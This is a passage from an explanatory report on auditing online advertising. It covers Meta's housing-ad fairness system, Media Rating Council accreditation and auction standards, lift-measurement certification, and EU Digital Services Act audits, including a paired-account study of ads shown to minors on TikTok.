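Meta also adds random noise to the racial counts so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. Imana and colleagues doubt that this protects much, because anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. They also complain that Meta has not told the public or the reviewer how much noise it adds. But Guidehouse reports that Meta's agreement with the department defines the noise settings, so the reviewer may know more than outsiders do. Meta gave Guidehouse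 evidence that the noise raises measured variance on average, which would make the targets harder to meet. For ads with few impressions, it can have the opposite effect.

### What the targets leave out

Imana and colleagues object to the targets themselves, first because they count impressions. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero. Meta could therefore reduce variance by showing an ad repeatedly to a few people in the group that had seen too little of it. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people each ad reaches.

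Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Since 19 per cent of ads may exceed the 10 per cent limit for race, Meta could in theory leave its largest campaigns uncorrected. To gauge the effect, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19 per cent of these accounted for 79 per cent of the 1.3 billion impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target while correcting ads that make up only about a fifth of impressions.

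Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole and have no evidence that Meta uses it. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence that Meta does not, because in mid-2024 coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300, though an ad with 1,001 impressions is still small. Guidehouse could check this properly with the file it already receives by calculating the share of impressions, as well as the share of ads, that falls within each limit.

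The formula also allows an ad to pass when it reaches nobody in a small group. Suppose Black users have an eligible ratio of 10 per cent, and an ad reaches none of them while white users receive the extra impressions. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent, which is within the limit. The ad would fail the stricter 5 per cent test, but 39 per cent of ads are allowed to fail that test.

Measuring sex and race separately creates another gap. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black men and half to white women, both variances can be zero even though no Black woman has seen the ad. Upturn, an American non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, makes this criticism in general terms in its guide for lawyers and regulators, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025). Ebadolahi adds that the system does nothing about disability, national origin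 or other traits that the law protects. The eligible ratio also depends on earlier ad delivery, and Ebadolahi would prefer a benchmark that does not. The guide draws on Imana and colleagues' research, and two of those researchers commented on the guide, so it is not independent support for their findings.

The last objection concerns *levelling down*, which means making two groups equal by taking from the better-off group without giving anything to the other. Suppose an ad with a 50/50 benchmark gets 600 impressions among white users and 400 among Black users. If the system cuts impressions among white users to 400 and changes nothing else, variance falls from 10 per cent to zero, but Black users see the ad no more often than before. Nothing in the settlement prevents total impressions from falling.

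How much this matters depends on what the ad offers. Only one household can rent a particular flat, so a Black applicant may benefit if fewer white applicants hear about it. The settlement also covers housing ads from mortgage lenders and insurers. If they will serve everyone who qualifies, a Black applicant does not benefit from fewer white applicants seeing the ad.

### The same ad with and without the system

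To find out what the system does in practice, Imana and colleagues adapted the paired-ad method. They ran pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The team did not use real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare them and may reject undeclared ones.

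Each audience contained 30,000 North Carolina voters, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The two ads in a pair went to separate but similar audiences so that they would not bid against each other. The team tested race and sex separately and repeated every test on three sets of audiences, for 36 pairs in total.

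The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratios of the ads that had the system switched on. Those averages were 42 per cent Black, 58 per cent white, 45 per cent men and 55 per cent women. On its own, this benchmark would be circular, because it assumes the system works in order to test whether it works. But the team also estimated how many of the voters in each group had matching Meta accounts. That gave 43 per cent Black and 57 per cent white, with the same split between men and women, so the benchmark is probably close to the true eligible ratios.

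The system clearly reduced racial skew. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it fell below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. There was less skew by sex to correct, since 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5 per cent without the system. The outside test and the commissioned review reached the same conclusion on the question set out in the settlement.

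But switching the system on also reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8 per cent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by an average of 12 per cent. The advertiser pays the extra cost, and the dashboard does not show the cause. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups being compared, a result known as levelling down.

These averages come from small campaigns in one state. The system also took a few hours to have an effect, so a one-day test may not show what happens over a month. Rival advertisers may have bid more for one audience than the other, although random assignment and repetition make this unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Imana and colleagues later corrected a mistake in their figures for men and say the correction did not change their conclusions.

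### Ads outside the settlement

Meta went further than the settlement required. Austin (2023), the company's vice president of civil rights, wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta had extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States and would soon extend it to housing and job ads in Canada. The settlement's targets did not apply to any of these ads, and Guidehouse did not review them.

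Imana and colleagues tested the American extension by declaring the hair-product ad to be a job ad or a credit ad. Black users received 60 to 65 per cent of the ad's impressions when it had no declaration, and 43 to 44 per cent when it was declared a housing ad, close to the benchmark of 42. They received 55 to 60 per cent when it was declared a job or credit ad, and variance stayed above the 10 per cent limit that applies to housing ads.

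The test used one ad and three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Meta may also have chosen looser settings for these categories, which it was entitled to do. Still, an advertiser or job-seeker who read Austin's announcement would reasonably have expected the system to work about as well for jobs as for housing. In this test, it worked well only where Meta had a binding target and someone was checking it.

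### Splitting the budget

Part of the extra cost might be unavoidable, since rival advertisers may pay more to reach some groups than others. To test this, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, and at a lower cost per person.

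Advertisers could use this method if they knew everyone's race, but few have that information, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting by race. Meta would have to divide the budget itself, using its own estimates of race. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta already moves advertisers' budgets automatically in products such as Advantage+. But Meta would then have to sort individual people by estimated race. Under the settlement, it proposed to use race only in aggregate measurements, and its existing bidding model never receives a person's race. Splitting the budget is easier to explain to an advertiser, but it uses sensitive information more directly.

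Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions either. Imana and colleagues use the method to show that Meta could have reduced skew at a lower cost to advertisers and the public, but they do not present it as a finished solution. Guidehouse had no reason to look for a cheaper method because the settlement set no limit on cost.

### After 27 June 2026

The court could enforce the settlement only during its term, which was due to end on 27 June 2026. The government also promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations during that time. The parties could ask the judge to change the agreement or end it early, but the docket shows no such request by November 2025.

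Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened on that date, or whether the Variance Reduction System still runs. The settlement called for a review every four months until it ended, but the department's page lists none after the fifth. In September 2026 Meta still treated housing as a special category of advertising, according to a copy of its help page kept by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. So advertisers still declare housing ads, but the page doesn't show what Meta does with the declarations.

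An outsider could test whether the system still works, without Meta's help, by repeating all 36 of Imana and colleagues' pairs, which would cost $1,440 in advertising. If declaring an ad as housing no longer affected who saw it, Meta would probably have switched the system off or weakened it.

### Meeting the target

Meta has pointed to Guidehouse's reviews as confirmation that the system works as promised. Austin called the system an important step towards fairer advertising and argued that Meta could not wait for experts to agree on the best approach. Before the launch, the Justice Department concluded that the system would substantially reduce variance, and the results from Imana and colleagues' ads support that conclusion.

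AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, was sceptical from the first year. Imana and colleagues report that, in a 2023 article, it found important gaps in the information in the compliance reports, questioned whether the system would work in other areas and called for "adversarial audits" by people fully independent of Meta. The later results for job and credit ads give some support to its doubts about other areas.

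A more adversarial reviewer with Guidehouse's data would still have missed the effects on reach and cost. The data included impressions but not how many people saw the ads or any prices. Guidehouse could ask for more, but Meta only had to supply what was necessary to check the targets. The department and Meta had agreed on what counted as success before the first review began.

In one of the hair-product pairs, for example, the ad's variance by race was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. A reviewer applying the settlement's formula would have correctly recorded that the ad met the limit with the system, even though it reached fewer Black people and fewer white people than it did without the system.

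## Industry accreditation of measurement and auctions

Guidehouse recalculated a result for every housing ad in Meta's files, but the advertising industry's own auditors mostly certify procedures. They check whether a company counts clicks, prices ad slots or measures lift as it has described and in line with a published standard. A sound procedure makes a correct result more likely, but certifying it does not show that any particular figure is right.

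### The Media Rating Council

The Media Rating Council grew out of US House committee hearings on television and radio ratings in 1963 and 1964. According to the council's chief executive, the committee concluded that regulation would burden the government and probably achieve no more than the industry could on its own (*Written Testimony of George W. Ivie*, Ivie, 2009). The industry then set up and paid for a body to audit the ratings.

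The Media Rating Council now audits about 110 products, according to its *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026). Its members are media companies, advertisers, agencies and trade associations. Companies that only supply measurement, such as the ratings firm Nielsen, cannot join. Every member has a seat on the board, and Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?* reports that there are around 170 seats.

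The council members who vote on a measurement service are its users. Broadcasters gain from ratings that make their audiences look large, and advertisers gain from ratings that make those audiences look small, so each side has a reason to watch the other. No member represents the people who see the ads. This matters little for counting clicks, but it makes the council unlikely to check whether a housing ad reached Black tenants.

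### From application to vote

A company submitting a digital product for the first time, such as a retailer seeking accreditation for the clicks it reports to advertisers, must begin with a *pre-audit*, a trial run. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Policy Updates* (2023) allows the company to withhold the findings from the council's members and keep its application off the website until the council's staff and the auditors have reviewed the pre-audit with it. If the company withdraws after that review but before the full audit, the staff may show the findings to a members' committee.

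An accounting firm carries out the full audit. According to the Media Rating Council's *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008), the council alone selects and engages the firm, which must be independent of the company it audits. The auditors test how the retailer collects and processes its data, how it filters out *invalid traffic*, such as clicks by bots, and whether it describes its method accurately. In 2009, Ivie told Congress that the reports could run to 400 pages.

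A committee of members with an interest in that medium then reads the draft report and questions the auditors, and the retailer can comment. The committee votes on a recommendation, a larger committee considers it, and the board takes the final vote. To keep its accreditation, the retailer must go through an audit every year.

The retailer pays for all this, so an accreditation audit is a commissioned audit, although the retailer has no say in who conducts it, whereas Meta proposed Guidehouse. AdExchanger puts the cost of an audit in the tens of thousands of dollars, and PPC Land says it can reach hundreds of thousands for large operations. Ivie testified that the Media Rating Council charged companies only the direct cost of their audits and was funded by its members' dues. Under its *MRC Standard Setting Process Participation Policy* (2024), the council has since begun charging outside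 organisations $5,000 a year to help draft standards. Members and companies undergoing an audit take part free, and journalists may not take part.

The Media Rating Council publishes its standards, a quarterly list of decisions and a letter for each accredited service. Only its members, the auditors and the audited company may read the audit reports. The council's *Benefits of Membership* lists access to these reports, which describe each service's strengths and weaknesses, among the reasons to join. A large agency that is a member can read what the auditors found wrong with a platform's click count, while a small non-member shop buying the same clicks sees the seal, the letter and the platform's own description of its method.

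Without confidentiality, a company would be reluctant to open its systems to auditors, because its rivals could read the report. According to the Media Rating Council's *Audit and Accreditation Process*, audits also have a "highly beneficial psychological effect", because staff work more carefully when they know an accountant may check.

### What the council has accredited

The table shows some of the main accreditations in force in mid-2026. It draws on the Media Rating Council's quarterly decisions and on its chart of the large platforms, which it updated on 9 July (Media Rating Council, 2026). An ad is *viewable* if it appeared on the part of the page shown on the screen.

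| Company | Figures with accreditation |
|---|---|
| Google | Clicks on search ads; impressions and viewability of YouTube video ads |
| Meta | Viewability of ads in the Facebook and Instagram feeds |
| Amazon | Impressions, clicks and viewability of many display and video ads; total clicks on Sponsored Products |
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | Impressions and clicks |
| Walmart | Impressions, clicks and click rate |
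| TikTok | None of its own; the measurement firm DoubleVerify has accreditation for video ads on TikTok |

These figures show what the platform delivered, not whether the ads caused any sales. The Media Rating Council has standards for measuring outcomes, which TV Technology's *MRC Releases Final Version of Standards for Outcomes Measurement and Data Quality* calls a notable advance, but the chart's outcomes column is empty for every platform. The closest case is Epsilon, an advertising company that is not on the chart. In September 2025 the council renewed Epsilon's accreditation for "correlated outcomes" (Media Rating Council, 2025). As the name suggests, these are purchases that may have happened without the ads.

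Amazon's case shows how narrow an accreditation can be. In June 2026, the Media Rating Council (2026) renewed its accreditation of Amazon's click counts for Sponsored Products. Two months later, the FTC sued Amazon over the prices it charged in its ad auctions. The council and the FTC could both be right, because a platform can count clicks correctly and still overcharge for them.

Advertisers can easily assume that accreditation covers more than it does. Google's accreditation for *brand safety*, which means keeping ads away from content that advertisers find objectionable, covered YouTube but not the partner sites where Google also shows video ads. The council's website did not mention the exclusion. Pinelli, the council's head of digital standards, conceded that advertisers could misread the accreditation, and wrote in *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council* that the council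 needed "to be more explicit" about such limits.

Companies can also leave the accreditation process. In September 2025 the council revoked Meta's brand-safety accreditation for Facebook and Instagram because Meta had withdrawn from the process. TikTok, which was still seeking accreditation, dropped out that December, which the Media Rating Council (2026) attributed to a "lack of intent to engage in third-party audit". Neither departure means that auditors had found a fault, but a company that expects a bad report can leave before the members vote, and the public notice would be the same.

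### Nielsen's accredited ratings

A service can follow an accredited procedure and still produce doubtful results, as the council found with Nielsen's main national television ratings. The council accredited this service in January 2025. It combines data from set-top boxes, smart televisions and a panel of households, and uses machine learning to estimate who is watching.

Nielsen's National Big Data + Panel service counted an average of over 10 per cent fewer impressions among people aged 25 to 54 in the first half of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. The Media Rating Council called such changes "seemingly unusual" in *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026). People may have been watching less, but the auditors and council members also found that some groups, such as Spanish-speaking households, were underrepresented in the panel. In September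 2025 the council told Nielsen that it had to make four improvements to keep its accreditation, including better estimates of who was watching and an independent source for the number of homes with each kind of viewing technology.

Nielsen adopted the independent source in February 2026 and planned to change its models in April, but then postponed the remaining changes until 31 August because customers wanted more time to assess them. The Media Rating Council thought this reasonable and left the accreditation in place, according to its *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update* (2026).

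The annual audit helped the council identify problems and press Nielsen to fix them. But for more than a year, advertisers bought and sold on figures that carried the council's seal while the council had doubts about them. Marketing Brew (2026) quotes Cunningham, a long-standing critic of Nielsen, who said that every problem had been visible by May 2025 and called the process an "MRC-delivered get-out-of-jail-free card".

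The council acted more firmly in 2021, when it suspended the accreditation of Nielsen's national ratings. S&P Global (2021) reported that Nielsen had acknowledged that leaving out homes with only a broadband connection biased its figures. But Ivie told an online seminar that removing an accreditation is "very, very hard", because it unsettles a market that uses the ratings to set prices. Removal is more disruptive when more of the industry relies on the service.

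### The auction standards

The council's *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* extend accreditation from ad measurement to ad auctions. The idea came from Ben Hovaness of the advertising group Omnicom. According to AdExchanger's *The MRC Wants Ad Tech To Get Honest*, Hovaness had been collecting platforms' published auction rules since 2014 and was surprised that no industry standard required platforms to publish them. The council published the final version in January 2026.

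The council asks platforms to explain the auction they run and to report enough data for advertisers to check the explanation. With a few exceptions, it does not tell platforms how to design an auction, so one that is expensive for advertisers could qualify as long as the platform describes it accurately.

In a closed-loop auction, the platform must disclose whether it charges a first price, a second price or a modified second price, and how it calculates the amount charged from the winning bid. If it sets a *reserve price*, the least it will accept for an impression, it must disclose this, report the figure before and after the auction, and apply the same figure to every buyer.

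Amazon's soft reserve, the subject of the FTC's lawsuit, shows why both rules are needed. The Media Rating Council defines a reserve price as the price below which the platform will not sell. But a bid below Amazon's soft reserve can still win, so Amazon could argue that the reserve-price rule does not apply. Amazon would still have to disclose the soft reserve under the rule on how bids are turned into prices. That disclosure would have warned the executive who bid $5 on every keyword.

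The standards also cover how platforms adjust bids before the auction. The advertiser enters a *nominal bid*, and the platform adjusts it for factors such as relevance and the chance of a sale to produce the *effective bid*. The platform must name these factors, explain how it scores an ad's relevance and report the scores. It must also explain how it predicts purchases and have those measurements independently validated. This validation goes beyond certifying a procedure because the validator has to compare predictions with what people did.

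The platform must explain who wins an auction by reporting each factor in the decision and its relative weight. Meta already publishes its formula. Under the standards, an advertiser would also see the values Meta enters into that formula for a given ad.

Platforms must announce material changes to the auction in advance, estimate their effect on advertisers and keep a version history. If the FTC's account is correct, Amazon would have failed this requirement when it introduced the soft reserve in 2019 and when it lifted its limit on surcharges in December 2021.

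For auctions run by machine learning, the council adds two kinds of documentation. The first lists the factors that contributed most to an ad's placement and price. The second covers the models' training data, known limitations and current *objective function* (the quantity the software tries to maximise), including the weight of each part of the function and how often the platform updates the weights. An advertiser could learn from this whether a system it had asked to maximise sales was also giving weight to the platform's revenue.

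### Why outcomes are not enough

Some platforms would prefer to report only outcomes, such as cost and sales, because a system that keeps learning is hard to describe. The council replies that complexity makes disclosure more important. An advertiser that sees only that it is losing auctions cannot tell whether the cause is its own mistake, such as a low bid or a poor ad, or a fault in the auction, such as a bug or a hidden fee.

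In the earlier example of two shoe shops, shop B loses the slot if the platform's model predicts a 1 per cent chance of a sale when the true chance is 2 per cent. If B sees only the outcome, it may decide that its $12 bid is too low. To win, it would have to bid more than $17, paying extra to make up for the platform's mistake.

If the platform also reports the prediction, B can compare it with its own sales. B would need many impressions to do this, because the right prediction differs from person to person. But if the platform keeps predicting a sales rate of 1 per cent and the actual rate is consistently 2 per cent, B knows to complain to the platform instead of raising its bid.

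To keep the cost down, the council lets platforms report on a sample of auctions or give averages for a whole campaign, which weakens this check. An average would reveal an error that affects all of B's impressions, but it could hide one that affects only mobile phones or only the hour before midnight.

Platforms may also keep their exact algorithms private. B could see the main factors and their weights but could not recalculate the price of a click, so it would depend on the auditors to confirm that the software follows the published description. The auditors would examine the system once a year, and the council says a disclosure describes the system at one point in time and does not guarantee how it will behave later.

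Nor would full disclosure of the auction tell B how many of its sales were incremental.

### No accredited auction so far

Nearly 70 companies and organisations helped draft the auction standards, including Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. Google declined to take part, according to a Wall Street Journal report that MediaPost's *An Industry Push For Ad Auction Transparency Standards* summarises. MediaPost names Amazon as a participant, but AdExchanger reports that Amazon stayed out, and it is missing from the council's final list. Helping to draft the standards does not commit a company to an audit. TikTok is on the list, although it had withdrawn from the accreditation process a month before the council published the standards.

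The Media Rating Council had not accredited any platform's auction by July 2026. The auction column in its chart of large platforms is empty, and its lists of decisions for January to March and April to June do not mention an auction (Media Rating Council, 2026). An audit may be under way. Accreditation can be slow. Cuende, which measures outdoor advertising, finished its pre-audit in August 2021, and the council did not review the company's first full audit until March 2024. Six months without an accreditation is therefore weak evidence that the platforms have refused.

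The council cannot compel anyone to apply. Hovaness hopes that large advertisers will press the platforms, and told AdExchanger that the project would move ahead "if there's enough advertiser interest". But few advertisers can credibly threaten to stop buying from Google or Amazon. Courts have more power over the platforms. MediaPost reports that in September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist, ordered it to be more open about its ad auctions.

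### Rules for AI

The Media Rating Council (MRC) has audited some uses of machine learning for years, such as models that detect bots. Its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement*, published in July 2026, explains how its existing rules apply to AI. The guidance matches seven existing standards, including those for auctions, to nine principles: explainability, compliance, fairness, transparency, security, data protection, reliability, accountability and adaptability.

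Most of this reinterprets old rules. For example, the council's basic standards, which date from 1964, require a ratings service to disclose how its survey sample differs from the population. The council now applies that rule to the data used to train a model. It admits that in several areas it has no defined metrics or needs more specific minimum requirements. So an auditor can check that a company tests its models and discloses their errors, but may have no agreed limit on how large those errors can be.

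While the council works on new rules, it suggests questions for advertisers to ask their suppliers. One of the most useful is what a supplier treats as the truth when it tests a model. Google, for instance, would answer that it tests its modelled purchases against attributed purchases, not incremental ones.

The new rules are behind schedule. In July the council expected to finish them in phases during 2026 and early 2027. On 10 November it said it would publish a first draft for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second by the middle of the year. It did not explain the change, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*. In the November announcement, the council also added chatbot ads to the plan. It would need to decide, for example, what counts as an impression when an ad appears in a conversation.

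In the July guidance, the council also promises work on buying agents run by sellers, meaning software that buys ads for an advertiser but belongs to the company selling the space. The seller could have the same conflict of interest as a platform that sets its customers' bids, with even fewer decisions left to the advertiser. The council lists other risks, including *algorithmic collusion*, in which pricing or bidding programs arrive at prices that benefit their operators without any person agreeing to it. The council has not yet said what sellers would have to disclose.

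### Certifying lift measurement

The Alliance for Audited Media, another non-profit auditor, certifies how companies measure whether ads caused sales. It launched this certification in June 2026 for *commerce media*, the advertising that retailers and delivery apps sell on their own sites (Alliance for Audited Media, 2026). The companies it certifies are its clients, so this too is a commissioned audit.

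To be certified under the Alliance for Audited Media's *AAM Incrementality Certification Compliance Guide*, a company completes a checklist and submits documents about its methods, data, reports and disclosures. The Alliance compares these documents with industry guidelines and points out gaps. Once satisfied, it issues a report and a seal, which it reviews each year. The company must define what would have happened without the ads, deal with bias and explain its method's limitations to customers. The guide does not describe the Alliance running its own experiment or recalculating the lift of past campaigns.

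The Alliance accepts a wide range of methods, including randomized experiments, statistical matching, marketing-mix models and "proxy" measures such as the number of buyers who are new to a brand. These differ greatly in reliability, as Gordon and colleagues found when they compared matching with Facebook's experiments. A reviewer might reject a careless use of matching, and the company must disclose which method it used. But an advertiser who sees only the seal cannot tell whether a company measures lift with a random holdout or a model.

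DoorDash, the delivery company, was among the first to qualify. DoorDash (2026) announced in September that the Alliance had reviewed DoorDash's own lift measurement for two formats, Sponsored Products and Sponsored Brands. The review covered the method, data governance, framework for causal tests, calculations and disclosures to customers. Advertisers can conclude that a separate organisation found that DoorDash's lift measurement met the guidelines.

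The certification does not confirm that any DoorDash campaign produced a particular lift. In March, six months before announcing the certification, DoorDash (2026) advertised "up to 30%" lift "on average", which leaves unclear whether 30 per cent is an average or a maximum. Neither DoorDash nor the Alliance says that the certification covered this figure.

DoorDash announced the certificate alongside results from other firms, so readers can easily confuse the two. In one study with the research firm Circana, a drinks company's ads on DoorDash brought in an extra 59 cents of in-store sales per household. This result comes from one advertiser, and DoorDash's announcement omits the cost of the ads per household, so a reader cannot work out whether the ads made a profit. The Alliance for Audited Media also encourages the confusion by promising advertisers "greater confidence in the results" in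 the summary of its *DoorDash Advances Transparency in Incrementality Measurement with AAM Certification*.

Accreditation justifies some extra confidence in a platform's results, because a company with a sound method makes fewer mistakes. But even a perfect method produces some wrong answers. Suppose a platform runs flawless lift tests for 40 advertisers whose ads have no effect. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, about one of the 40 campaigns will show a statistically significant increase in sales by chance alone. The platform could publish that one as a success story next to its accreditation seal, and the certificate would still be accurate. To judge the claim, an advertiser would need to know how many tests the platform ran and the results of the other 39.

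## Audits required by European law

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, requires the largest platforms in the European Union to hire an auditor at least once a year to check whether they are obeying the act, including rules on advertising. Applying to the Media Rating Council, by contrast, is voluntary.

### The yearly audit

The audit is compulsory for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, and that they have until the end of December to comply with rules that include advertising transparency.

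The platform selects the auditor, signs the contract and pays, so these are commissioned audits, although the law calls them independent. Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the year after. It must not have audited the platform under this law for more than ten years in a row, and its fee must not depend on the result.

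The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform to check these conditions itself before it hires a firm. The rules exclude a firm that recently helped design the platform's compliance checks, but not one that audits the platform's financial accounts. None of the conditions stops a platform from hiring a different firm after an unfavourable report.

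Auditors get much wider access than Guidehouse did, which worked mainly from files that Meta prepared. They can demand any data they need, including personal data, and can enter the platform's premises, question its staff and use its computer systems and test environments. The platform must not influence their choice of methods.

The platform influences the standard that the auditors apply. Before the audit starts, it gives them the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and they must base their criteria on these. For example, a platform's benchmark for a properly labelled ad might be that the word "Ad" appears somewhere on it. If the auditors find that every ad meets this benchmark but think the word is too small to notice, their conclusion under the Commission's rules would be "positive with comments".

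The other possible conclusions are "positive" and "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's compliance with the law negative. Auditors who lack the evidence to reach a conclusion must explain why. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to say what it will do about the auditors' recommendations, which it may reject if it gives reasons.

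According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, the platform must publish the report within three months of the audit but can remove confidential information. The public still learns more from these reports than from the Media Rating Council's, which are confidential.

### The rules on advertising

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to label each ad and tell the viewer whose ad it is, who paid for it and the main criteria used to target it. The largest platforms must also keep a public, searchable archive of their ads, including how many people each one reached. Each ad must stay in the archive for a year after it last ran.

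The law also restricts *profiling*, the use of software to analyse or predict a person's interests, behaviour or other characteristics from personal data. Platforms may not show anyone ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. They may not show any ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.

The law gives qualifying researchers access to large platforms' public data so they can study the risks these platforms pose to society. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data.

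These audits test whether platforms meet their legal duties, not whether advertisers get the sales they pay for. If Meta labelled every ad, kept a complete archive and never profiled a child, its auditors could report full compliance with those duties even if its ads had caused few of the purchases on its dashboard. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, has made advertising somewhat more transparent for advertisers. But the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the improvements have been piecemeal, and that advertisers still know too little to make informed decisions about where to spend.

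### What EY and KPMG checked

The first audits covered August 2023 to June 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the published reports on four platforms. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The table summarises how the two firms checked compliance with three duties. The first duty concerns *recommender systems*, the software that chooses which posts and videos a user sees.

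| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube distinguishes minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" | Relied on the age that users gave; Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, so did not examine how TikTok determines age |
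| Do not target ads using sensitive data | Found that advertisers could choose only from approved targeting options | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used | Tested whether the system blocked ads containing banned keywords |

A setting that did nothing would have passed EY's check of Facebook. EY's check of YouTube would probably have caught such a setting, but EY did not state in that report how much the recommendations changed. KPMG tried to determine whether TikTok's settings had worked all year, but reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence" about every change TikTok had made to its recommender.

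Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Under the Commission's rules, auditors should give a negative conclusion when they are confident that the platform broke the rule being audited, not when they lack evidence. Someone who compared only the conclusions could easily think a platform was worse when its auditor was just more candid.

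The checks on minors were even weaker. EY published neither a method nor an error rate for its finding about YouTube, so readers cannot tell how often the system mistakes teenagers for adults. At Meta, a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 when signing up would count as an adult, so the auditors would not record a breach if that child saw ads based on profiling. KPMG withheld its opinion on TikTok because the Commission was already investigating the company.

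The auditors checked for explicit violations of the rules on sensitive data, but a system can reach the same people indirectly. Even if advertisers cannot select people with diabetes, a system looking for buyers of glucose monitors might learn to show the ads to people who watch videos about insulin. A list of approved targeting options, a contract with the advertiser or a keyword filter would not reveal this, because the system selects these people when it delivers the ads.

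EY and KPMG followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard, and used methods from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, watch procedures, question staff and repeat some of the checks themselves. Solarova and colleagues argue that these methods suit systems that work the same way from day to day, such as company ledgers, but not software that keeps retraining on new data. They also warn against relying on a platform's own explanations. In earlier research they cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

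In the auditors' defence, the law does not define "reasonable certainty" or specify how much evidence is enough. The published reports also omit confidential annexes, which may contain some of the tests that appear to be missing. Later audits may be better. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge these limits and accept that auditors might see the problems differently. They also have an interest in the argument because they develop the alternative method they recommend, simulating users and recording what the platform shows them.

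### TikTok's ads to minors

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind that three of the same researchers helped to run in December 2025. The team set up automated TikTok accounts in pairs, with one account giving its age as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair gave the same sex, followed the same interest and browsed at the same time through internet addresses in Germany. Auditors can use paired accounts to learn which ads a particular kind of user sees, rather than who sees a particular ad, as in a paired-ad audit.

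Each account spent a day searching for videos on its topic and watching, liking and saving them. It then browsed TikTok's main feed for an hour a day for ten days. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's interest, and the account watched, liked and saved the matching videos and skipped the rest. The team analysed three pairs of accounts, one each for beauty, fitness and gaming. It dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because both the software and the researchers had trouble classifying the videos.

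The team divided the ads into three types. *Formal* ads are those that someone paid TikTok to show. *Disclosed* ads are posts that a creator or brand has labelled as a paid partnership or promotion. *Undisclosed* ads look commercial but have no label.

The Digital Services Act counts content as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. If a cosmetics brand pays TikTok to show a lipstick video, TikTok may not use profiling to choose which minors see it. The ban does not apply if the brand pays an influencer instead, even when TikTok's recommender picks the influencer's video for a 16-year-old because she likes make-up.

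Another AI model classified each video from three of its frames. Two researchers checked 113 of the videos by hand, and each agreed with the model about the type of ad in roughly nine out of ten. The table combines the results for the three accounts in each age group.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Formal ads | 28 (1.2%) | 515 (11.0%) |
| Disclosed and undisclosed ads | 237 (9.9%) | 566 (12.0%) |

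TikTok showed the minors' accounts very few formal ads, but other commercial videos made up almost as large a share of their feeds as of the adults'. Creators had labelled only 14 of the minors' 237 commercial videos. The share of commercial videos depended heavily on the account's topic. The younger beauty account received 148 of the 237, or 23 per cent of its feed, compared with about 5 per cent for each of the other two minors' accounts.

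To find out whether the ads followed each account's interests, the team calculated:

**profiling effect = share of the account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic among same-age accounts with other interests**

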